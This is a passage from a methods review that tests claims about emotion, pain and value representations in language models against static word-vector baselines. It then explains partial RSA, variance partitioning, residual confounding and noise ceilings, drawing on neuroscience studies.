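Hollowell also found that the higher the cosine between two vectors, the more their scores on these documents tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two measures. This is weaker support than it seems, because two directions with a high cosine give similar scores on almost any input. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two measures would match exactly whatever the text was about.

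### Recognising an emotion from averaged words

Hollowell's baseline uses embeddings that Google trained together with the rest of Gemma, while Barenholtz used GloVe, word2vec and fastText, which are unrelated to the models under study. The stories came from an independent replication in which a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote about 12 emotions using the original prompt. Removing stories that broke the ban on emotion words left 709.

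Barenholtz built one direction per emotion from three-quarters of the topics and tested each direction on the rest. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen story about the emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen story about another emotion, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averaged word vectors reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classification among the 12 emotions using these vectors was correct for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common emotion.

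Even without any stories, using the word vector of the emotion's name as the direction gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. The ban had removed the names from the stories, but the remaining words were close enough to each name to indicate the emotion.

Stories that a language model writes under a ban may be unusually stereotyped, so Barenholtz also tested human-written Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Word vectors reached 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment with an emotion name, a synonym or a related form lowered this by only about a point.

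These results show that a model can pass this kind of test without context, but not how much better a language model would do. Barenholtz reports no language model's score on the same stories, and 12 emotions are easier to tell apart than 171. In Hollowell's follow-up on all 171, a baseline that used only word counts matched emotions between two halves of the 205,200 stories, with different topics in each half, and found the right emotion about 88% of the time. Averaged word vectors cannot reproduce some of Sofroniew and colleagues' other evidence, which comes from steering the model and from texts that change a single quantity while keeping nearly the same wording.

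### The pain axis

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a direction for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The main dataset has 200 sentences that describe a situation and end in "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions such as anger and disgust, bad states of the world, harmless bodily sensations or neutral events. The pain direction is the mean activation for the pain sentences minus the mean for all the controls, after a cleaning step like the one for emotions.

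The direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences not used to construct it. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. In an independent review, the best classifier based on surface features of the words reached 0.73. On a second dataset, which uses fixed sentence templates, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.94 for the language models and 0.77 to 0.80 for the static vectors.

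The models outperformed static vectors more clearly on a harder contrast, between pain and intensely positive experiences. Static vectors separated the two only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, while Tagliabue and colleagues report a separation in all 25 models. The static vectors' weak separation suggests that their direction partly reflects emotional intensity.

A high AUC might still mean that the direction represents unpleasantness in general. The first version of the study answered this with the low cosine between the pain direction and a fear direction, 0.12 on average. In later versions, Tagliabue and colleagues show that this number depends on what they subtract. They rebuilt every direction by subtracting the neutral sentences only, and then again by subtracting all the controls. Barenholtz did the same with static vectors:

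| What each direction subtracts | Pain and fear: language models | Pain and fear: static vectors | Pain and negative emotion: language models | Pain and negative emotion: static vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method (all controls for pain, neutral for the rest) | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Neutral sentences | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| All controls | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

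The low original value is a construction artefact. To see how it arises, measure each category's mean from the mean of the neutral sentences, and call the resulting vectors p (pain), f (fear), n (negative emotion), w (bad states of the world) and b (bodily sensation). The neutral category is then zero, and the original pain direction is

v = p − (f + n + w + b)/5

Its dot product with fear is

v·f = p·f − (f·f + n·f + w·f + b·f)/5

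The reported cosines with fear are 0.58 for pain, about 0.7 for negative emotion and about 0.6 for bad states of the world. If all the vectors have length 1 and bodily sensation has a cosine of 0 with fear, subtracting the controls lowers the dot product of pain and fear from 0.58 to 0.58 − (1 + 0.7 + 0.6)/5 = 0.12. This matches the published value exactly, but partly by luck, because the calculation ignores the cleaning step and the change in the length of the pain vector. Even so, the subtraction is clearly enough to remove most of the overlap, whatever the model represents.

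A difference-of-means vector describes a concept relative to a reference, and its cosines change with that reference, so neither 0.12 nor 0.58 is the true similarity of pain and fear. Tagliabue and colleagues argue that the part of the pain direction left after subtracting the controls is still distinct from fear. The table supports this, but static word vectors leave the same kind of remainder, so this remainder is not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

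*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) builds more emotion directions with the same method in Llama 3.1 8B. The pain direction's cosine was 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. In a space organised by meaning, pain would probably be closer to anger than to joy. The choice of controls may also explain this result. The original controls include anger but not joy, so subtracting them would remove what pain shares with anger and keep what it shares with joy.

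### What the word vectors miss about pain

In the third version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own static baseline. They confirmed that static word vectors separate pain from controls, at 0.84 to 0.88, but found that the language models' pain direction has properties the word vectors lack.

One advantage of the language models over static word vectors is that their pain directions were more consistent between datasets. With the original method, the directions from the freely worded sentences and from the templates had a cosine of 0.61 in the language models and 0.14 to 0.30 in the static vectors. The language models' cosine rose to 0.92 when both directions were computed by subtracting only neutral sentences. The static vectors' cosine might rise too, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

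A stronger result comes from 420 short conversations. In some the user insults or manipulates the model, in others the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are neutral. The researchers read the activation at the point where the model is about to reply. The average score on the pain direction, in standard deviations across all the conversations, was 0.43 for harm to the model, −0.60 for the user's suffering and −0.35 for neutral talk. The gap between the first two was 1.03, while the same gap for the four sets of static vectors ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

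The two groups of conversations differ in wording as well as in who gets hurt, so the researchers also rewrote 60 of the hostile ones to aim the same words at the user, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", for example. The pain score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the type of hostility, and fell in at least 22 of the 25 models for each type. An average of word vectors would hardly change, since nearly all the words are the same, so the language models do seem to use context here.

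But the context they use may have little to do with the model itself. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke the hostile lines and the user was about to reply, the gap was still 0.98. It also persisted when they told the model it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. The direction seems to represent harm to whoever speaks next. The researchers accept that these tests cannot separate the model's own state from its position as the next speaker.

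### Places and dates

The best evidence on what advantage a language model has over static word vectors comes from work on places and dates, a less contentious subject than emotion and pain. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on the activations for names to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Barenholtz repeated this with about 39,600 places and 37,500 people. Averaged word vectors explained 50 to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42 to 57% of the variance in years, while the activations of Llama 2 7B explained 87% and 78%.

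Part of that gap came from ambiguous names, because averaging the word vectors in a name cannot distinguish between places or people that share it. Barenholtz therefore tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each of which describes one place or person. These vectors explained 79% of the variance in coordinates, compared with 89 to 90% for Llama 2 on the same items, and 80% of the variance in years, compared with 82%.

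Much of Llama 2's advantage over the averaged words lay in putting places in the right country. Assigning every place the average position of its country would explain 96 to 97% of the variance. Within countries, Llama 2 ordered places only weakly, though better than any static vectors did. Its typical error was about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent during training, none of the representations, including Llama 2's, could place it.

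The word vectors match much of Llama 2's accuracy but not all of its precision. The comparison cannot show whether Llama 2 has a rough map or just richer associations between words. The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so current models may have a larger advantage over word vectors.

### Scenes without emotion words

A direct way to weaken the vocabulary explanation is to describe emotional situations without emotional language. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) does this with 96 short scenes covering eight emotions, with each emotion set in three different topics. One grief scene describes a table laid for two, cold coffee, a photograph and a small urn.

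Probes on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters distinguished these scenes from neutral ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. One of the probes also classified all 24 neutral scenes with similar detail and length as neutral, so they were not just responding to vivid writing. Probes for the specific emotion reached 0.93 to 0.99, slightly below the 0.999 to 1.000 they reached on texts with explicit emotion words. The drop was smaller in the larger models.

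Keeman concludes that the models do more than spot keywords. That is fair for explicit keywords, but the check on the scenes used lists of emotion and sentiment words. Such a list would not include "urn", whose word vector would be close to those of words about death and mourning. Barenholtz's Reddit test shows that word vectors depend little on emotion names. Running the same probes on averaged word vectors for Keeman's scenes would show how much the models add beyond those vectors.

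Topic may also have helped the probes. Each combination of emotion and topic has four scenes, and Keeman split the scenes into training and test sets without confining each topic to one set. A probe could then classify a test scene about bereavement as grief because it resembled training scenes about bereavement, without using anything it shared with scenes about grief over a lost career.

The geometric results were much weaker than the decoding results. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it expressed. Keeman also ran 48 tests of whether scenes of the same emotion were unusually similar across topics, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. The samples were too small for this to count as evidence against shared emotion clusters, but the scenes provide no firm evidence for them either.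 Keeman estimates that most of the tests had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

### Geometry that different models share

Hollowell's follow-up shows that agreement between separately trained models about how emotions are arranged is not enough to show that the models have discovered something about the world. A rotation and rescaling fitted to most of the emotions in one Gemma 2 model correctly located nearly every remaining emotion in another. When Hollowell repeated this with the input embeddings, it located every remaining emotion in all 30 ordered pairs of models, so the models already agree on the arrangement before their first layer runs.

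Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, report agreement between models that is harder to explain this way. They compared 23 base models from six families, using general vocabulary rather than emotions. They report that the agreement does not reduce to word co-occurrence statistics, and that it collapses when they scramble the context around each word. They used a centred measure and compared the results with shuffled data, so a high average similarity could not have produced the agreement.

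They also studied how context shifts a word's activation. They recorded activations for about 1,000 words, each in a neutral sentence frame and in frames that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Subtracting a word's neutral activation from its activation in another frame gives a displacement. The word's initial vector is present in both activations and cancels, so the displacement contains only what the layers added.

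The displacements had a common structure across models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a held-out word would move in one model from its similarities to other words in another model, with better than baseline accuracy. Static vectors carried some information about displacement, since words with close neighbours in word2vec tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). But a fixed vector has no displacement, so a baseline that averages word vectors could not reproduce the cross-model result. Applying the method to the 171 emotion words would test whether models also share a contextual geometry of emotion.

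## Partial correlation and variance partitioning

A static embedding baseline shows how much of a finding word choice could produce, but not whether a model's geometry fits a theory of values or emotions better than word choice would predict. Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because photographs of the same kind of scene also tend to look alike. They use two related calculations, partial correlation and variance partitioning, which treat the concept and the confound as competing predictors of the same matrix.

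### Partial RSA

Suppose a researcher collects texts about several human values and builds three RDMs. M contains the distances between the model's activations. V is a hypothesis matrix in which texts about the same value are close. L contains lexical distances, such as the fraction of words that two texts do not share. Suppose the three matrices correlate as follows:

r(M,V) = 0.60, r(M,L) = 0.70, r(V,L) = 0.70

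If wording were the only link between M and V, their correlation would be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The actual figure exceeds this by only 0.11. Partial RSA divides the excess by a measure of how much M and V still vary once wording is out of both:

r(M,V given L) = (r(M,V) − r(M,L) × r(V,L)) / √((1 − r(M,L)²) × (1 − r(V,L)²))

With these numbers, the partial correlation of M and V given L is 0.11/0.51 = 0.22. The logic is easier to see in a longer method that gives the same answer: predict M from L with a straight line, predict V from L the same way, and correlate the two sets of errors. The correlation of M and L given V is 0.49, so wording keeps much more of its correlation with M than the theory of values does.

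To test the result, the researcher shuffles the text labels in M and leaves V and L as they are. Shuffling V instead would break its link with L, and the shuffled data would no longer contain the confound.

### Splitting the explained variance

Variance partitioning uses regression. The researcher predicts M from V alone, from L alone and from both together, and notes each R², the share of M's variance that the regression explains. For a single predictor, R² is the squared correlation, so V alone explains 0.36 and L alone explains 0.49. For both together,

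R²(V,L) = (0.60² + 0.70² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.51

Subtraction then gives the parts:

| Part | Calculation | Share of M's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to V | R²(V,L) − R²(L) | 0.02 |
| Unique to L | R²(V,L) − R²(V) | 0.15 |
| Shared by V and L | R²(V) + R²(L) − R²(V,L) | 0.34 |
| Unexplained | 1 − R²(V,L) | 0.49 |

The partial correlation of 0.22 and the unique share of 2% both measure what V explains beyond wording, although 0.22 looks more impressive. Squaring it gives about 0.05, which is V's unique variance divided by the 0.51 of the variance that wording leaves unexplained. Many studies report shares of the explained variance rather than the total, which would make V's unique share 5% and the shared part 65%.

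The number of parts in a variance partition grows quickly with the number of predictors, from seven with three predictors to 31 with five. LeBel, Jain and Huth (2021), in *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, used five sets of features, ranging from the sound of speech to its meaning in context. They judged a full partition too complex to interpret, so they instead calculated the variance that each set uniquely explained, then compared the contextual features with each of the other sets.

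### Who owns the shared part?

Two-thirds of the explained variance in the running example is shared between wording and values. The three correlations are equally consistent with attributing all of this shared variance to wording or all of it to values.

To see why, suppose the three matrices have only a hidden similarity S in common, which correlates at 0.775 with M, 0.775 with V and 0.904 with L. Multiplying these numbers in pairs reproduces the correlations of 0.60 between M and V and 0.70 between L and each of the other two. S could be similarity of wording, in which case the model tracks only words, and V fits M because texts about the same value use similar vocabulary. But S could also be the true similarity of the values that the texts express. The model would then track only values, and L would fit M better than V does because vocabulary reflects fine differences between values that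 a matrix of zeros and ones cannot represent.

Only evidence from outside the correlations, such as texts in which wording and values come apart, can decide between the two stories.

### Scene categories in the brain

Dima, Perry and Singh (2018), in *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, used partial RSA to test whether the brain groups scenes by category or by appearance. They showed 19 people natural scenes, urban scenes and scrambled images while recording their brains' magnetic fields. Each image came in three versions: complete, with only coarse detail (low spatial frequencies), and with only fine detail (high spatial frequencies). They had equalised brightness across all the images and contrast within each version.

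In one study of vision, researchers correlated the brain's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) with a category matrix after partialling out matrices for spatial frequency and for the overall layout of edges in the image. The category matrix still correlated with activity in visual cortex about 180 milliseconds after an image appeared, at up to 0.14. When they also partialled out contrast, the correlation with spatial frequency weakened, but the category effect appeared at the same times and places.

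This category effect appears to survive its confounds, but Dima and colleagues did not detect it in a stricter test. A classifier trained on the coarse images did no better than chance on the fine ones, and the same was true in reverse. The recordings were noisy, so the failure may reflect low sensitivity. But the largest distances in the category matrix are between scenes and scrambled images, which differ in many local details that the control matrices may not capture.

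Variance partitioning is useful when there are several plausible explanations. In *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) compared three matrices for 30 kinds of scene. The first was based on the actions people said they could perform in each scene, such as playing sports, the second on the objects in the scene, and the third on features from a late layer of an image-recognition network. Twenty people viewed the scenes in a brain scanner and, on another day, arranged them on a screen by similarity.

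| Unique share of the explained variance | People's arrangements | Parahippocampal place area |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 37.6% | 0.3% |
| Network features | 29.0% | 71.1% |
| Objects | 1.4% | 5.3% |

In the parahippocampal place area, a brain region that responds strongly to scenes, the action matrix correlated significantly when the researchers tested it alone, but the other matrices also explained almost all of the variance it explained. Researchers who tested only actions would have reported that the region represents what people can do in a place.

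Groen and colleagues' results also show why the total explained variance should be reported along with each share of it. In another scene region, actions had the largest unique share, at 41.5%. But the total was very small, none of the three matrices correlated significantly with that region, and the region's activity patterns did not replicate across two sets of photographs.

Groen and colleagues had chosen their scenes to keep the three matrices as independent as possible. They sampled sets of categories by computer, rejected the first 10,000, and took the next set that made the matrices more independent than any of those had. The matrices correlated at only 0.23 to 0.26, and the variance shared by all three in people's judgements was 8.4%, compared with 27.4% in an earlier study of 311 categories. Choosing the stimuli this way thus removed much of the overlap that the statistics could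 not assign to any one matrix. It also changed the network features' unique share, which was only 7.1% in the earlier study but rose to 28.0% when the researchers restricted that study's data to the 30 new categories. The shares therefore depend on the stimulus set as well as on the brain or model, and a share found with one set of texts may not hold for another.

### How people and models arrange words

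Researchers have since applied these controls to language models. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) asked 40 German speakers to pick the odd one out from sets of three nouns, which together covered all 9,880 combinations of 40 nouns. They built a human RDM from the choices and compared it with RDMs from fastText, word2vec, GPT-2 and two versions of BERT. They used only the input embeddings of GPT-2 and BERT, so all five RDMs come from static vectors, and the results do not show what the models' layers add.

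All five model matrices correlated with the human matrix, from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec. Iaia and colleagues then tested whether concreteness, which distinguishes a word like "table" from one like "justice", explained these correlations. After they partialled out word frequency, length and spelling, the concreteness matrix correlated at 0.53 with the human matrix and at 0.06 to 0.30 with the model matrices.

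These controls changed almost nothing. For word2vec, the correlation with concreteness was 0.28 before and 0.29 after. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the researchers had already matched the concrete and abstract words for frequency, length and spelling. Matching left these properties almost unrelated to concreteness, so they could not confound it, and partialling them out is a weak test of whether they would matter in ordinary text.

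They also removed concreteness from the vectors themselves. They fitted a regression on several hundred other words to predict a word's vector from its concreteness, subtracted the prediction from the vector of each of the 40 nouns, and rebuilt the RDMs. The correlation with the human matrix fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec. Removing frequency, length or spelling lowered it by less than 7.6%.

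Removing a feature from the vectors can give a different result from removing it from the RDM. If we take 0.53 as the correlation between concreteness and the human matrix, partial correlation lowers word2vec's correlation with the human matrix from 0.53 to about 0.47, while subtracting concreteness from the vectors lowers it to about 0.39. Partial correlation removes whatever is proportional to the difference between two words' concreteness. Subtraction removes a direction from the vectors, and that direction's effect on the dot product depends on the product of the two words' values along it.

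Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness and not on other dimensions. The match between people and models dropped when concreteness was removed, which supports a role for it, but something else must account for the roughly four-fifths that remained. Concreteness also correlated at 0.93 with imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture), and removing imageability had a significant but less consistent effect in four of the five models. The study used 40 words, too few to separate the two cleanly.

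### Removing the similarity of the inputs

A confound can also make two networks look alike. Most networks, even ones that do nothing useful, give nearly identical images similar activations in their early layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this. It mainly uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares two centred similarity matrices on a scale from 0 to 1.

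Let K be the similarity matrix at some layer of a network and K⁰ the similarity matrix of the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues replace K with

dK = K − a × K⁰

where a is the number that makes the remainder as small as possible. They do this for both networks and compare the remainders. The step is the same as in partial RSA, with the input matrix in the place of L. (The remainder may no longer be a valid matrix for CKA, so they also drop its negative eigenvalues and rescale it.)

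They illustrate the effect by comparing the first layer of two pairs of image networks on 20 images. One pair came from adding heavy random noise to every parameter of a trained network. The other pair was the trained network and a version trained further on similar images.

| | Two random networks | Two trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Deconfounded CKA | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the random networks looked more alike than the trained ones. After it, they still scored 0.43, so the correction does not reduce the similarity score of unrelated networks to zero. Researchers therefore need random networks for comparison even when they apply the correction.

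A larger test compared 50 pairs of trained networks with random pairs. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA distinguished none of the trained pairs from one kind of random network and 28% from another, while deconfounded CKA distinguished every trained pair from both kinds. From the fifth block onwards, neither measure distinguished more than 4%. One reason may be that deep layers transform the inputs so much that subtracting a multiple of K⁰ no longer isolates their influence.

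For a language model, the nearest counterpart to K⁰ is a matrix of input embeddings or word overlap. The results for deep layers suggest caution with language models, because claims about values and emotions usually concern their middle or late layers.

### What untrained models share with brains

Comparisons between language models and brains provide a striking example of simple features accounting for a sophisticated finding. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL predicted people's brain responses to language better than 42 other models. Such models also did surprisingly well with random parameters, and some researchers concluded that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like.

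Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-examined the data. In the main dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time. The researchers measured how much of a model's success a set of simple features could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(simple + model) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)

Sentence length and a sentence's position in its passage accounted for 98.4% of the untrained model's score in one experiment and 100% in the other. The model represents both features even though its parameters are random. A step in each layer pushes the average of a token's activation slightly above zero, and the researchers summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences got larger totals. The model also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, and even random position vectors make sentences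 at the same position resemble each other.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi et al., 2026) extended the analysis and found that, in all three original datasets, position and word rate (the number of words per measurement) accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained. These datasets therefore no longer provide evidence that the architecture alone is brain-like.

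The trained model is a harder case. Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity and found that they accounted for more and more of its score:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The last two rows are not confounds in the usual sense, because telling a computer mouse from an animal and representing the structure of a sentence are both part of understanding language. The formula also assigns all the shared variance to the simple features. In the running example, it would assign 93% of what V explains to L, even though the hidden similarity S could be a similarity in values. Its result is best read as an upper bound on what the simple features account for.

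Hadidi and colleagues also found that the way some studies split their data inflated the scores. These studies assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so information about which sentences were neighbours can raise a predictor's score. The researchers built a predictor from that information alone, with no linguistic features, and it matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets. Its score fell to zero when they held out whole passages.

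Some studies avoid this problem. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found only one that used random splits. Studies with longer recordings often still find that better language models predict brain activity more accurately.

### Confounds that the researcher measures badly

Partial correlation controls for a confound only as well as the researcher measured it. If the measure is imperfect, some of the confound's influence remains and can look like an effect of the concept. This is called residual confounding.

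Suppose that wording fully explains a correlation of 0.64 between M and V, because each correlates at 0.80 with the true similarity of wording. With a perfect measure, the partial correlation is zero. Now suppose the measure has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance reflects true similarity and the rest is unrelated noise. The noise lowers its correlations with M and V from 0.80 to 0.80 × √0.7 = 0.67. The partial correlation becomes

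(0.64 − 0.67²) / (1 − 0.67²) = 0.35

The researcher would report that values matter even after controlling for wording, although they have no effect at all. Small errors in the measure are enough to produce a visible remainder:

| Reliability of the lexical matrix | Partial correlation when the true value is 0 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that this mistake produces very high rates of false positives under conditions common in psychology. They report that the error rate rises with sample size and can approach 100%, because a large sample makes the spurious remainder statistically significant. RSA on hundreds of texts yields tens of thousands of distances, so a significant result does little to rule out this mistake.

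Counts of shared words have no random error, but they imperfectly measure the surface similarity that affects the model. For example, they count "truth" and "truthful" as different words, and they would have missed the effect of spelling on the similarity of numbers. As long as these gaps are unrelated to V and M, they act like noise.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. As PLOS explained on its blog, a researcher with only one measure of the confound can work out how reliable it must be for the conclusion to hold. In the running example, correcting for unreliability changes the numerator to 0.60 − 0.49/reliability, which is zero when the reliability is 0.82. The partial correlation of 0.22 is therefore evidence for values only if the reliability of L is above 0.82, and a plain count of shared words may well be less reliable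 than that.

*From Associations to Activations* addresses the same question on a larger scale, with 5,000 nouns and eight language models. It predicts the similarity of words inside a model from the model's own answers in word-association tasks. It tests the regression on held-out words, which prevents the kind of leak that random splits caused in the brain data. The answers improved the predictions even when the regression also included fastText, BERT and the average geometry of the other models. This is good evidence that the answers carry extra information about the activations. But testing on held-out words does not rule out residual confounding, so some of the improvement could come from word associations that fastText and BERT capture poorly.

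### Confounds with the wrong shape

Ordinary partial correlation also assumes a straight-line relation between the confound and the activations. If sharing a first word makes two texts much closer but sharing a tenth hardly matters, a straight line misses part of the effect. If the measure that best fits this curve correlates at 0.84 with the plain count of shared words, the plain count controls for the confound only as well as a measure with a reliability of 0.7 would, since 0.84² is about 0.7.

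Replacing values with their ranks, as Dima and colleagues did, straightens most curves that only rise or only fall. Another check is to add squared and higher terms. Cui and colleagues did this in one image network and found that the extra terms improved the fit slightly in the deeper layers and barely at all elsewhere.

A confound matrix can have a more basic fault that neither remedy fixes, as the example of text length shows. In the earlier example, the texts about honesty were short and the texts about power were long. The cosine was 0.91 for two short texts, 0.99 for two long ones and 0.95 for a mixed pair. With many texts, half of them short, the hypothesis that the power texts form a tight cluster correlates with the similarity matrix at 0.83, entirely because of length.

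The obvious control for length, a matrix of length differences, does not remove the artefact here. It gives short pairs and long pairs the same distance of zero, and the average cosine across those pairs is almost exactly that of the mixed pairs, which have one short and one long member. The control matrix therefore correlates with the similarity matrix at only 0.02. Partialling it out raises the correlation for the power cluster from 0.83 to 1.00, so the artefact looks like a perfect result that has been controlled for length. A matrix of each pair's combined length would have exposed the artefact.

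### Overlapping predictors and negative variance

The length example also produces a negative share of variance. The cluster hypothesis alone explains 68%, the length differences alone explain almost nothing, and together they explain 100%. The shared part is then 68% + 0% − 100% = −32%. Statisticians call this suppression, which occurs when one predictor improves another by removing variation from it that does not help prediction. Suppression can be harmless. For example, if people's similarity ratings partly reflect wording and the model ignores wording, removing wording from the ratings should improve the fit. A negative shared part is a reason to check whether the suppression is harmless.

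Negative values also arise from noise, because a regression with more features can fit chance patterns in the training data and then predict new data less accurately than a smaller regression. Feghhi and colleagues found that adding the untrained model's activations to sentence length and position made predictions worse, which would make the model's unique share negative, so they chose the best combination of features for each location in the brain. LeBel and colleagues instead adjusted their estimates by the smallest amount that made every part at least zero. This adjustment would also hide genuine suppression.

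Strongly correlated predictors cause a different problem, because little of each varies independently of the other and small errors in the measured correlations then have a large effect on the partial correlation. In the running example, an error of 0.01 in r(M,V) changes the partial correlation by 0.02. If V and L correlated at 0.95, the same error would change it by about 0.045. In the four toy sentences about honesty and power, topic and word overlap correlate at 0.94. The partial correlation for topic is 0.60, but lowering topic's correlation with the activations from 0.88 to 0.84 would reduce it to 0.39. More data would help stabilise such an estimate but would not reduce the overlap between the predictors.

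### Controlling away the concept

An analysis can overstate a concept's importance because of residual confounding or understate it because of over-control. A text can affect a language model only through its tokens. If a passage about honesty produces activations typical of honesty, words such as "truth" and "lied" probably carried much of the information. Removing all the activation variance that vocabulary predicts can therefore remove the concept along with the confound.

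Suppose the hidden similarity S is the true similarity of values, so that the model represents values and nothing else of interest, and suppose L is replaced with a better lexical matrix that follows S perfectly. L's correlations with V and with the model both become 0.775. Their product, 0.60, equals the raw correlation between V and the model, so the partial correlation for V is exactly zero. The researcher would conclude that wording explains everything, when L only correlates better with the model because it is a more accurate measure of values than V.

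The choice of lexical matrix therefore matters as much as the formula. A matrix of shared word forms contains little information about meaning. Static vectors also capture word meaning independent of context, such as the similarity between "honest" and "truthful". Sentence vectors from another language model may represent the values themselves, so controlling for them could remove the structure being tested. Cui and colleagues met the same difficulty when they removed the similarity structure of the previous layer instead of that of the inputs. This helped distinguish trained networks from random ones in deep layers, but it also discarded what all the earlier layers had computed.

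Control matrices built from human judgements can also pick up the property being tested. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, chose pictures so that long and compact shapes were equally common among foods, tools and animals. They asked one group of people to judge the objects' similarity by type and another to judge it by shape alone. The two matrices still correlated at 0.57, apparently because people could not fully ignore what the objects were. Shape explained almost no unique variance in the brain regions that respond to tools. But because the shape matrix contained some information about type, the variance that the two matrices explained jointly could be due to either shape or type.

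Hadidi and colleagues raise this doubt about their own position features. In one of their datasets, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of a sentence. A feature that counts word positions would predict that rise whether the brain was tracking position or meaning.

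## Noise ceilings, reliability and chance levels

A badly measured confound can make a theory look better than it is, but errors in measuring the geometry itself make every theory look worse, including the true one. A correlation of 0.60 between a hypothesis matrix and a model's activations might therefore be close to the best possible score or well below it. Neuroscientists find out which by estimating a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any hypothesis could reach with the available data.

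### Two bounds on a perfect score

Two people who view the same pictures in a brain scanner produce different RDMs, partly because scanners are noisy and partly because people differ. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) estimate an upper and a lower bound on the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the average of all participants' RDMs. This average includes the participant's own noise, so the result is too high. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the average of the others. That average is noisy because it comes from a limited number of people, so the result is too low.

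If 12 people take part and the RDMs of any two of them correlate at 0.25, the true ceiling is √0.25 = 0.50, and the upper and lower bounds are about 0.56 and 0.44. Adding participants brings the bounds closer together but does not raise the ceiling, because the hypothesis is still compared with each person's noisy RDM separately.

A hypothesis that scores below the noise ceiling leaves room for a better one, but if the ceiling is very low, a poor score is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned more than 100 two-month-olds and found that RDMs from one region at the side of the visual cortex hardly agreed between halves of the group. The quality of the scanner's signal there did not explain this. With so little agreement, no hypothesis about what the infants had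 in common could have scored well in that region.

Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A over Spearman's correlation for hypothesis matrices made of zeros and ones, because these matrices predict many tied distances. Kendall's τ_A measures how consistently two matrices order pairs of distances. In their simulation, Spearman's correlation ranked two crude category matrices above the matrix that had generated the data, while τ_A ranked the true matrix first.

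### Where a language model's noise comes from

A language model gives almost exactly the same activations every time it processes the same text. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.999998 between matching vectors for 21 emotions, extracted from Llama 3.2 3B with two different software libraries. Repeating the measurement would therefore give an uninformative noise ceiling of 1.

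The texts are the main source of noise. A researcher who used 40 stories about fear could have used 40 others, paraphrases of the same ones, or stories generated with a different random seed. An independent set of texts is therefore the closest counterpart to a participant in a human study.

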